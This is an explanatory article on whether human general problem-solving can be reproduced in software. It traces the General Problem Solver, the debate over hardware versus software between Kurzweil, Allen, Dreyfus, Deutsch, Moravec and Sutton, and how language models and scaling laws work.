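# Whether human general problem-solving can be reproduced in software

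## The question and the first attempt to answer it

General problem-solving is the ability to solve, or learn to solve, many kinds of problem, including kinds the solver has never met. People appear to have it, since the same person can find a way round a closed road, work out why a lamp has stopped working and learn chess at forty, without having been given a separate method for each. Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to write, and more recently to train, programs that can do the same. They disagree about how close anyone has come, and some doubt that people have the ability at all.

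The dispute is about whether people solve problems by a general ability or by a large stock of particular skills that looks like one, whether a program could have such an ability, and whether faster computers bring that program nearer. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can consistently believe that human ability is general and that a program could share it, but that decades of faster chips have not helped anyone find that program. The ability is usually called general intelligence, and people also disagree about how wide a range of problems it has to cover.

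### Hardware, software and the universal machine

Hardware is the physical machine, including its processors and memory. Software is the procedure the machine follows to solve a problem. An algorithm, such as long division, is such a procedure written as a finite list of unambiguous steps. A program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can execute.

For a long time people wrote all programs by hand. To make a learned program, people instead write a training procedure that gradually adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, to improve the system's outputs on examples. The final parameters determine how the system behaves. They are still software, although nobody chose them one by one and often nobody can read them as a list of steps.

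A result from 1936 explains why software can be considered separately from the hardware that runs it. The British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, with a tape of squares that each hold one symbol, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given condition of the machine and the symbol it reads, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which condition to enter next. Turing then showed how to construct a single machine of this type, the universal machine, that reads the rule table of any other from its tape and carries it out. Ordinary computers are universal in the same sense, except that their memory is limited.

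So a slow computer with enough memory and enough time can compute anything that a fast one can. If human problem-solving is a procedure that a Turing machine could follow, an ordinary computer could in principle run it, and what remains is to find the procedure. Universality is no help with that. A universal machine will run whatever program it receives, but it solves nothing until it receives one, and the program may be good for exactly one task. (Universal intelligence is something else again, an ideal of doing well across all computable environments that no finite system reaches.)

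The line between hardware and software is less obvious in a mind. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, counted the mind's fixed mechanisms as its hardware and the contents of its memory as its software, according to *In Pursuit of Mind*, a survey of his research by Laird and Rosenbloom (1992). Yet Newell's own model of those mechanisms, Soar, was a computer program, so what he called hardware was also software in engineering terms.

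### From one task to many

Newell's first working AI program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. He wrote it with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. The program found its first proof on 9 August 1956 and eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. All its methods and knowledge concerned propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It was a narrow system, which is a program that handles one kind of task and cannot do another until someone rebuilds or retrains it.

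Much of AI's history consists of such systems. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, observed that the field advances largely by taking on one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements. He thought the history of AI could be written as a geography of the tasks its programs had mastered. But a longer list of mastered tasks does not show that any of these programs could take up a task not on the list.

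In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon set out to build a program that could reproduce human general problem-solving. They first had volunteers think aloud while working on logic problems, and compared the transcripts with the behaviour of the Logic Theorist. The match was poor. The volunteers were more goal-directed, choosing steps that would narrow the gap between the expression they had and the one they wanted. The General Problem Solver (GPS) used this as its central method. Laird and Rosenbloom recount that Newell thought GPS was the first program with "pretensions" to generality, because it separated the part that solves problems from the part that describes a particular task.

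Newell and Simon's thirty-page *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) reached an international audience in June 1959, at a conference on information processing in Paris. Computers and Automation (1959), an American trade magazine, chose it as one of three papers to reprint out of fifty-five. The same issue summarises an opening speech by André Danjon, the director of the Paris Observatory. He said a computer would have made it easier to discover Neptune, which required long calculations, but would not have spared Einstein the work of conceiving relativity.

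### Means-ends analysis on three discs

GPS treats every problem as a search through states using operators. A state is a situation, such as an arrangement of pieces on a board. An operator is an action that turns one state into another, and Anderson (1993) defines it by what must be true before it can apply and what it changes. The states and operators together make up the problem space. GPS searches this space using means-ends analysis.

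1. Compare the current state with the goal and list the differences.
2. Pick the most important difference.
3. Find an operator that reduces it.
4. If the operator can apply, apply it and return to the comparison. If it cannot, make it a subgoal to reach a state in which it can, and work on that subgoal by the same four steps.

The Tower of Hanoi is a small example of all this. Three discs, small, medium and large, are stacked in order of size on peg A, and pegs B and C are empty. The task is to move all three to C, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose the program ranks differences by disc size, largest first.

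At the start all three discs are in the wrong place. The most important difference is the position of the large disc, and the operator that would remove this difference is "move the large disc to C". The program cannot apply it because two discs lie on top, so it sets a subgoal of getting the small and medium discs onto B. It compares the current state with this subgoal and finds that the larger of the two, the medium disc, is on A instead of B. It cannot apply "move the medium disc to B" either, because the small disc is in the way. The small disc has to leave A without landing on B, so the program sets a further subgoal of moving it to C. This is the first move that nothing blocks. The program makes it, then returns to the suspended operators one by one.

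| Move | What the move achieves | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small to C | Frees the medium disc | medium, large | empty | small |
| 2. Medium to B | Takes the medium disc off the large one | large | medium | small |
| 3. Small to B | Empties peg C | large | small, medium | empty |
| 4. Large to C | Removes the most important difference | empty | small, medium | large |
| 5. Small to A | Frees the medium disc again | small | medium | large |
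| 6. Medium to C | Removes the next difference | small | empty | medium, large |
| 7. Small to C | Reaches the goal | empty | empty | small, medium, large |

Seven moves is the minimum for three discs. The same steps can plan a journey, because the method itself need not contain anything about discs or aeroplanes. Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of a traveller in Pittsburgh who wants to be in an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a flight. The traveller must first get to an airport and buy a ticket, so these become subgoals.

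In the Hanoi example, however, much of that knowledge is in the ranking of the differences. If the ranking is reversed, so that the small disc matters most, working through the same steps by hand takes thirteen moves. The small disc goes straight to C, where it is in the way of the medium disc and has to come off again. The method runs smoothly with the large disc ranked first because no later move disturbs a disc that has reached its place at the top level of the problem. *Sufficient conditions for the success of GPS* (1969), by George Ernst, who wrote his doctoral thesis on GPS, examines when the method is guaranteed to work.

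### What a person had to supply

Ernst and Newell's book *GPS* (1969) reports the fullest test of the program's generality, on eleven kinds of task. Seven were puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, missionaries and cannibals crossing a river, a father and two sons with a small boat, a monkey reaching for bananas, three coins to turn over, water jugs, and the seven bridges of Königsberg. The other four were integrating symbolically, proving theorems in the predicate calculus (a richer logic than the one the Logic Theorist handled), parsing sentences, and continuing a series of letters.

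For each task, a person first had to write a description that specified how to record a state, which state to start from and which to reach, what the operators were and when they applied, which differences mattered and in what order, and which operators reduced each difference. The descriptions for three of the puzzles are outlined below.

| Task | What a state records | Operators | Differences |
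|---|---|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | How many of each stand on each bank, and where the boat is | Take one or two people across, if cannibals then outnumber missionaries on neither bank | Too many people still on the starting bank; boat on the wrong side |
| Monkey and bananas | Where the monkey and the box are, and what the monkey is holding | Walk, push the box, climb it, grasp the bananas | Empty hand; box in the wrong place; monkey in the wrong place |
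| Water jugs | How much water each jug holds | Fill a jug, empty it, pour one into the other | Wrong amount in a jug |

This is evidence that one method can work for many tasks. The Logic Theorist could not have solved the water-jug problem, however it was described. But the table also shows how much of each problem a person had solved before the program started. Once someone has decided that the monkey's position matters and the colour of the box does not, and that "push the box" is one of four actions to consider, only a fairly short search remains. Laird and Rosenbloom count this among the weaknesses of GPS. They see knowing which operators and which aspects of a situation to include as a key insight in solving any problem, and GPS never addressed it directly.

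A puzzle that Newell and Simon gave to their volunteers shows how much the choice matters. Each letter in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a different digit, and D is 5. If a state records only which letter has which digit, there are 362,880 ways to fill in the other nine letters. A solver who also keeps track of carries and of odd and even numbers does far better. In the last column, 5 + 5 gives 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries over. The next column adds L to itself and then adds that 1, so R must be odd. The first column adds G to 5 without producing a carry, so R is more than 5. The solver now knows, without guessing, that R is 7 or 9. People can discover this richer representation while they work, but GPS had to keep the one its users had given it.

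The Königsberg bridge puzzle illustrates the same point. It asks for a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges exactly once, and no such walk exists. A program whose only operators are bridge crossings can try crossings until none are left. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that the walk is impossible by counting how many bridges touch each piece of land instead of trying different walks.

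Ernst and Newell were aware of all of this. They had already written a conference paper on the problem, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967). In the 1970s, Simon and John Hayes built UNDERSTAND, a program that addressed the choice of a problem space.

### Search, and what speed could do about it

GPS also had trouble with large problems. When several operators can apply in every state, the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step, so ten choices at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences. Means-ends analysis cuts this number by considering only operators that reduce a difference, but it helps only to the extent that reducing differences leads toward the solution. This usually worked on small formal puzzles, but on real-world problems, according to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*, the number of combinations grew too large to search.

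The volunteers coped better, which their way of planning may partly explain. In the transcripts, they briefly set aside the details of a logic problem, sketched a short plan, and then went back to fill it in. Newell and Simon added a version of this to GPS, which solved a simplified problem first and used the solution as a guide to the full one. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, GPS never moved back and forth between plan and detail as easily as people did. It also tended to go ever deeper into one subgoal, because the routine working on that subgoal had no access to the wider context.

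A faster computer might have overcome some of GPS's limits. Hardware did hold the group back. Newell recalled in 1991 that they had to abandon the version of their programming language he liked best, because the machines of the time had room for only 4,000 words of memory. More speed would also have let GPS search further and so solve somewhat larger puzzles. But a person would still have had to decide what the program should record about a monkey and a box, and that would have been just as much work.

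### Five positions

Researchers have drawn different lessons from this early attempt and the decades of work since. Some hold that faster hardware is not enough without the right software, but they disagree about what current software lacks. Others expect general learning methods to find that software, including its representations, given enough computing power. Several philosophers and scientists argue that no program can do what people do. Others object that human intelligence is not general, so there is no general ability to copy. Some say that AI systems have already reproduced human general problem-solving.

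Much of this depends on three factual questions. The first is whether people's mental abilities have a common source. The second is whether learning to solve one kind of problem makes a person better at a different kind. If it rarely does, the case for a general human ability is weaker, and a program would have less to match. The third is whether machines can learn new kinds of problems without a person doing for them what Ernst and Newell did for GPS.

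## The view that faster hardware is not enough without the right software

The General Problem Solver (GPS) would have needed a person to describe each puzzle no matter how fast its computer was. Many sceptics about human-level AI generalise from this, arguing that a faster computer only finishes the same program sooner and that nobody yet has a program that solves problems as people do.

People who hold this view are usually arguing against forecasts that rely on hardware trends. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of the trend in computer hardware. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later popularised the idea, dates the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence starts to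 pull far ahead of human intelligence, to about 2045. In a talk transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2013), he compared the computer he had shared as a student, which took up half a building, with a mobile phone that was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful. He counted this as a billionfold gain in computing for the same money.

### The argument of Allen and Greaves

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accept that the singularity may happen one day but object to Kurzweil's date for it. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, lays out their premises roughly as follows.

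1. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware.
2. That software can come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or from the independent invention of something equivalent.
3. Scientists have barely begun to understand human cognition, and their progress is too irregular to finish the job by 2045.
4. A copy needs much of the same understanding, because a scan of the brain's structure does not show how the parts behave.
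5. AI research is far from inventing an equivalent, and it is not improving exponentially.
6. So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

The conclusion follows if the three sources of software are the only ones and all three are slow, even if chips keep doubling in speed on schedule for decades. Allen and Greaves attribute the slowness to a "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. On this view, research on the mind gets harder as it advances.

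### What a thousandfold gain in speed buys

Arithmetic can test part of the claim that speed is no substitute for software. Suppose a program has ten choices at each step and no way of telling which is promising. Each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by ten, so a machine that can try a million sequences in the time available can search six steps ahead. A machine a thousand times faster can try a billion, but that lets it search only three steps further.

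A machine *k* times faster gains log *k* / log *b* steps, where *b* is the number of choices at each step. With ten choices, Kurzweil's billionfold gain adds nine steps. If speed doubles every two years, each further step takes more than six and a half years.

Software can do more by reducing the number of choices worth trying.

| Choices worth trying at each step | Full steps ahead with a million sequences | Full steps ahead with a billion sequences |
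|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 19 | 29 |

A program that can safely ignore seven of its ten choices looks twelve steps ahead on the slow machine, while blind search reaches nine on the fast one. But the table also shows that extra speed helps a better program more, since the same thousandfold gain adds three steps when there are ten choices and ten steps when there are two.

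Blind search also gains the least from speed, at least when the problem is large. On a small problem, speed can replace insight altogether. A machine that checks a million assignments of digits a second can try all those for DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT in under half a second, without deducing that R is odd. Speed also lets a trained system learn from more examples.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, adapts an example from Vinge, observing that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. In the search above, a fast enough machine will reach the answer because it is somewhere among the sequences. But the dog has no notion of a bishop or a legal move, so it would not consider any chess moves, however fast it thought.

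*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports two replies to the dog argument. An AI system might have much better mental representations than people have, or engineers might emulate a human brain in software. Both replies propose better software, so neither shows that faster hardware alone would be enough. Once such software existed, though, speed could add to it. An emulated person who thought a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours.

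Walsh is sceptical about runaway growth, but he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016. He also points out that no increase in speed can make an undecidable problem decidable. No program can answer such a problem correctly in every case, but as far as anyone knows, people cannot either, so this limit gives them no advantage over machines.

### How slowly software comes

In *A.I. Gone Awry*, the computer scientist Peter Kassan (2006) complained that even with unlimited computing power and storage, researchers would not know what to run, because "there aren't any programs". He estimated the size of a program that simulated the human cerebral cortex, which has about a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one line of code per synapse, the program would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which he put at 40 million lines. At the lowest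 error rate anyone had observed in software, it would contain about 20 trillion errors. Kassan concluded that the chance of completing such a project was effectively zero.

The estimate depends on programmers writing something for every synapse. Kassan concedes that the program might be fairly simple, with all the complexity in the data about each synapse, but dismisses the distinction between program and data as unimportant. The distinction may not matter for the size of the finished system, but it matters a great deal for the labour of making it, because nobody has to write or debug a trained system's parameters line by line.

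Kassan's history of Cyc is better evidence that software is slow to develop. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people type in what everyone knows. He predicted that by 1994 it would hold 30 to 50 per cent of "consensus reality" and begin to learn by reading, and that by 2001 it would match the breadth and depth of human knowledge. Lenat's main co-worker, R. V. Guha, left in 1994 and said the following year that people generally regarded Cyc as a failure. In 2002, the project's website still described Lenat as on "the threshold of success". This history is evidence against trying to write a mind's knowledge by hand, but it is weaker evidence about how long another method would take.

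Kassan offers some evidence from brain science for the complexity brake. Over thirty years, the estimated number of neurons in the brain had risen from between three and ten billion to a hundred billion. Researchers had also begun to suspect that glial cells, long thought only to hold the brain together, do more than that. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves making a similar point, that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among neural structures.

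New detail about the brain slows the search for software only if the software needs it. Someone copying a brain may need to know about glial cells, but someone inventing a problem-solver from scratch may not, just as an engineer can build an aeroplane without knowing how a bird grows feathers. Allen and Greaves argue that the complexity brake also slows AI research, but they offer less evidence for this. AI Impacts objects that they give too little evidence about the pace of either neuroscience or AI, and that nobody can predict a date without measuring both the rate of progress and the distance left.

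In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam puts numbers on a related idea, that each improvement in intelligence may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence. An AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 40 per cent more intelligent. The next gain would be 19 per cent, and all the gains together would never more than double the first system's intelligence. If difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, the gains would not shrink. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

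### Kurzweil's reply and the size of the genome

Kurzweil, who replied to Allen and Greaves within days, agrees with them that software is necessary. *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) lists among the familiar criticisms that hardware may grow exponentially while software is "stuck in the mud", and says he wrote his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, to answer them. Longer extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) show that he also accepts part of the argument that researchers need to understand the brain. He wants them to work out how each type of neuron behaves and how the larger modules connect, and then borrow the methods they find, rather than simulate a whole brain without knowing what its parts do. He and his critics disagree about how much anyone must understand first, and how long that will take.

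Kurzweil addresses how long it will take by comparing technology to a gas, which obeys precise laws as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He argues that individual inventions are likewise unpredictable but overall progress follows a smooth curve, and that when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, research shifts to the next. But the curves he cites measure the price and capacity of information technology, so they do not provide the reason Allen and Greaves had asked for to expect similarly smooth progress in software.

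Kurzweil's answer on how much there is to understand is stronger. He says Allen holds that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, which would leave an enormous amount of design to study. Kurzweil replies that the genome, a person's complete DNA, is too small to hold that much design. His argument depends on the following quantities.

- The human genome has about three billion letters, each of one of four kinds. A letter takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes six billion bits, or 750 million bytes.
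- Long stretches of it repeat. Kurzweil estimates that compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes, a figure that Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes.
- The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, so a list that named the neuron at the far end of each connection would take about 460 trillion bytes.

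The list is about nine million times larger than the compressed genome, which has only four bits for every million connections. Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome is uncertain, since he gave 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and 30 to 100 million in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because even the uncompressed genome is about 600,000 times too small to hold the list. The genome must instead specify processes that build similar circuits repeatedly, with chance and experience determining the details.

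The genome therefore limits how much design a brain can inherit, but an adult brain can contain more than it inherited because it has had decades of learning. Kurzweil grants this and adds that AI systems can learn too.

The byte count also leaves out whatever reads the genome. The biologist PZ Myers objected in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that DNA contains molecular tools, and that a brain develops from them through barely understood interactions between cells. Similarly, a program for a universal machine can be very short if the machine already has most of what the program needs built in. The genome relies on the chemistry of living cells, which a programmer starting from DNA would have to simulate or replace. As Skepticblog points out, Kurzweil and Myers agree that nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone.

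A short program may still be hard to find, so knowing its size does not tell us when we will find it. A program of fifty million bytes has 400 million bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. In a blind search through all of them, a machine a thousand times faster would cover programs only ten bits longer in the same time.

The genome does count against Allen and Greaves in another way. Natural selection produced the brain without understanding anything, so intelligent software does not in principle have to wait for a science of cognition. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, similarly objects that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves answered the scanning proposal with an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights. Nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a complete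 diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. This is a good answer to someone who has only a scan, but it does not apply to selection or a training procedure, either of which can keep whatever works without anyone knowing why. However, selection took hundreds of millions of years, so it is not evidence that intelligent software will arrive soon.

### Dreyfus on skill without rules

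Allen and Greaves treat the missing software as hard to find, whereas the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers were looking for the wrong kind of thing. He examined Newell and Simon's work in a 1960s study for the RAND Corporation, and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that skilled people do not follow rules, even unconsciously.

He and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how people acquire a skill in *Mind over Machine* (1986). A learner driver starts with a rule, such as changing gear at a certain speed. Later the driver notices things the rule leaves out, such as the sound of the engine, and eventually changes gear without thinking. If this is right, a programmer who asks experts for their rules will get the rules they followed as beginners. Kassan repeats the point and suggests that "expert systems", programs built from specialists' rules,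 should be called beginner systems.

The brothers tested the idea on a chess master, Julio Kaplan. He played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own. The test involved only one player, and its speed left little time for analysis anyway. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that Kaplan was consciously working through rules, though it does not show that his brain followed no procedure.

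Herbert Simon replied that intuition is recognition. An expert has stored many patterns, each with a response attached, and a program can also store and retrieve patterns. A program that drives a car also need not contain rules about driving. If it is trained, its rules may cover only arithmetic on its parameters, with no line about speed or engine noise, and it is still an algorithm.

Dreyfus had a harder objection, which was that people had to judge what was relevant for GPS. A program could have a rule for deciding relevance, but it would need another rule to say when that one applied, and so on endlessly. He thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and are already involved in a situation before they reason about it. A system that has learned what to respond to might also avoid it, without an explicit rule of relevance. In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the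 Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart gave artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting connections between simple units, better prospects than hand-written rules. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared a good deal of human life. Their objection had by then become a question about how a learner generalises, which experiments can help answer.

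### Deutsch on the missing theory

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, is certain that a program can reproduce human general problem-solving. In a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that the laws of physics let a general-purpose computer emulate any physical object as precisely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. Because brains are physical objects, he concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive tasks people can, must be possible. Yet he thought that the field had made no progress in sixty years, and he blamed its philosophy. In his view, people are distinctive because they create new explanations, which they do as the philosopher Karl Popper described, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He argues that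 programmers will not know what to program until someone can explain in detail how a mind does this.

The full essay, *Creative Blocks*, adds that this ability cannot be specified in the usual way. For a program that converts temperatures, a client can list inputs with the correct outputs. But if the client wants a new explanation of dark matter, they would have to think of the acceptable explanations in order to list them, so whichever one the program produced would not be new.

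That argument works against specifying a program by a list of answers, but a client can also specify a test. The Logic Theorist's programmers did not have to list its proofs in advance, because they could define a valid proof and let the program search for one. Deutsch can fairly respond that nobody has a mechanical test for a good explanation of dark matter. In that case, the missing piece is a way to judge explanations, which is narrower than a whole philosophy of mind and which a system might be able to learn.

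Like Kurzweil, Deutsch finds encouragement in DNA. He argues that because people can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for doing so must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that a single idea may be all that is missing. But those differences modify an ape's brain, which can already see, remember and find its way about. They may be few because they build on these existing abilities, which an empty computer lacks.

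Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, answered Deutsch in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that AGI was possible but saw less need for a philosophical breakthrough. He attributed the delay to hardware that had been too weak until recently, very little funding for AGI research, and the difficulty of integrating the parts. He argued that a mind consists of many subsystems that evolution has fitted closely to one another, and that most of the benefit comes when they work together. A researcher who builds a few of them separately may therefore have little to show for it, even if each is a real advance. Either man's explanation would account for sixty years of disappointing progress.

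More money and faster machines should help if Goertzel is right, whereas Deutsch has maintained that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, according to the notes on his talk in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and Its Risks*. He has since said what would change his mind, without which his view could be impossible to test. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, asked him whether a future model would be AGI if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that the model would also have to explain why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch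 considers choosing what to work on a large part of what makes a mind general.

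## The view that computing power and general learning methods supply the software

Allen and Greaves, Kassan and Deutsch disagree about what AI lacks, but all think people must work it out before a machine can have it. Other researchers think a general learning method will find the problem-solving procedure by itself, given enough data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system). Speed would then matter more than it did for GPS, because the extra operations would help find the software as well as run it.

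### Moravec's comparison with the eye

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to a version of this view in the early 1970s, when he found that a mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy wrote that existing computers were fast enough and that AI was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

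In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain, starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he put the requirement for the whole brain at 10^14, or a hundred trillion, instructions a second.

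The last step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that somebody has equally efficient programs for that work. Moravec's own estimate had changed considerably. In the 1970s, a rough count of switching operations gave him 10^12, and in the 1980s, scaling up the retina by number of neurons gave him 10^13.

He also attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers used stayed near a million instructions a second, because tight budgets and a growing number of research groups absorbed the gains. On this account, thirty disappointing years are weak evidence about whether the ideas were any good. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program rose, reaching 500 million instructions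 a second by 1998, and programs got better at reading print and transcribing speech.

Faster machines also changed how people made these programs. At ten million instructions a second, the good programs for reading print relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above a hundred million, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Moravec explained that such programs had too many parameters for a programmer to adjust, and that a learning procedure adjusted them better.

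Moravec expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions a second before 2030, and high-end graphics cards came close to that speed in the early 2020s, at least in simple arithmetic. His forecasts of machine intelligence were less accurate. *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI*, a critical blog post, quotes his 1977 prediction that machines would think as well as people within ten years if "software development keeps pace". The post objects that this condition needs a model of how software improves, which Moravec did not have.

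### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards for its actions), offered something closer to such a model. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he sees across seventy years of AI research and gives four examples. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a rival approach overtakes theirs by putting much more computation into search or learning.

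| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search, with learning from self-play, about twenty years later |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the shape of the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
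| Computer vision | Edges and simple solid shapes | Neural networks trained on images |

Sutton concludes that researchers should build only the methods of discovery into a machine and let it make the discoveries itself. He thinks the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that trying to write them down makes it harder to see how the process of discovery could work.

The examples fit Sutton's pattern, but less neatly than the table suggests. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, examined 200 million positions a second. According to Moravec, it also had a large database of openings and endings, and scoring functions that its builders had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Sutton grants that modern vision networks keep the notion of convolution, which means applying the same small detector at every position in an image. This builds in the knowledge that a cat in the left corner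 of a picture looks much like a cat in the right one. He also writes that computation brought results once "a means was found to put it to good use", and people had to find that means.

Sutton's examples also lack the breadth of human problem-solving. Search and learning are general methods, but each system in the table did one kind of task; Deep Blue, for example, could not play draughts. The examples are therefore good evidence about how to build a strong narrow system, but they leave open whether the same methods can produce a broad one.

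### How a language model acquires its procedure

Language models are a better test, because one round of training produces a system that attempts many kinds of task. Training starts with a great deal of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

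This procedure includes no instructions for arithmetic, but suppose the text contains many lines like "17 × 6 = 102". There are far more possible products than a model can store, so parameters that carry out some form of multiplication will reduce the loss further than parameters that only hold remembered answers. The same reasoning applies to predicting a line of computer code that depends on an earlier line, or the murderer's name on the last page of a detective story. This is the main argument for expecting a system trained on prediction to acquire procedures for solving problems.

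Developers then add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, just as nobody wrote out the Logic Theorist's proofs for it. The method needs a reliable checker and a model that already succeeds sometimes, because without successful attempts there is nothing to reinforce.

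Reinforcement learning has also trained models to reason at greater length before they answer. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which may be too little to answer a hard question directly. If it first writes out intermediate steps, every later token can build on them, and the model can try an approach and go back if it leads to a contradiction. GPS also worked through intermediate states, but a person had to define the states and operators for it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review by Anson Ho for a research group that measures trends in AI, cites an estimate that the first reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. Reasoning models use more computation for each answer, however.

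### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling means giving a learning system more compute, data and parameters while leaving its method largely unchanged. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, for how much this lowers the loss. A common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is a floor that remains however much compute the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss approaches the floor.

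Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used a loss floor of 1.9 and found an exponent of 0.093 for small language models. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81. A model with a loss of 4.4 is 2.5 above the floor, so ten times the compute should bring it to about 2.0 above the floor, a loss of 3.9. Halving the part above the floor takes about 1,700 times the compute. The exponent varies between studies. Gundlach and colleagues note that an earlier study, which used different data and a different way of splitting up text, found 0.154, which would reduce the compute needed for halving to about 90 times.

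These laws made scaling attractive to investors because they let a company estimate the result of a large training run from several small ones. But they predict the average loss over many tokens, and a skill that affects one token in a million barely changes that average. A model can lower its loss just by learning to spell more surnames. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a model fills in the right word from the words that usually occur near it, without using the passage that contains the answer. This lowers the model's loss without teaching it to look up information. Researchers can detect this by keeping the missing word the same and changing the clues.

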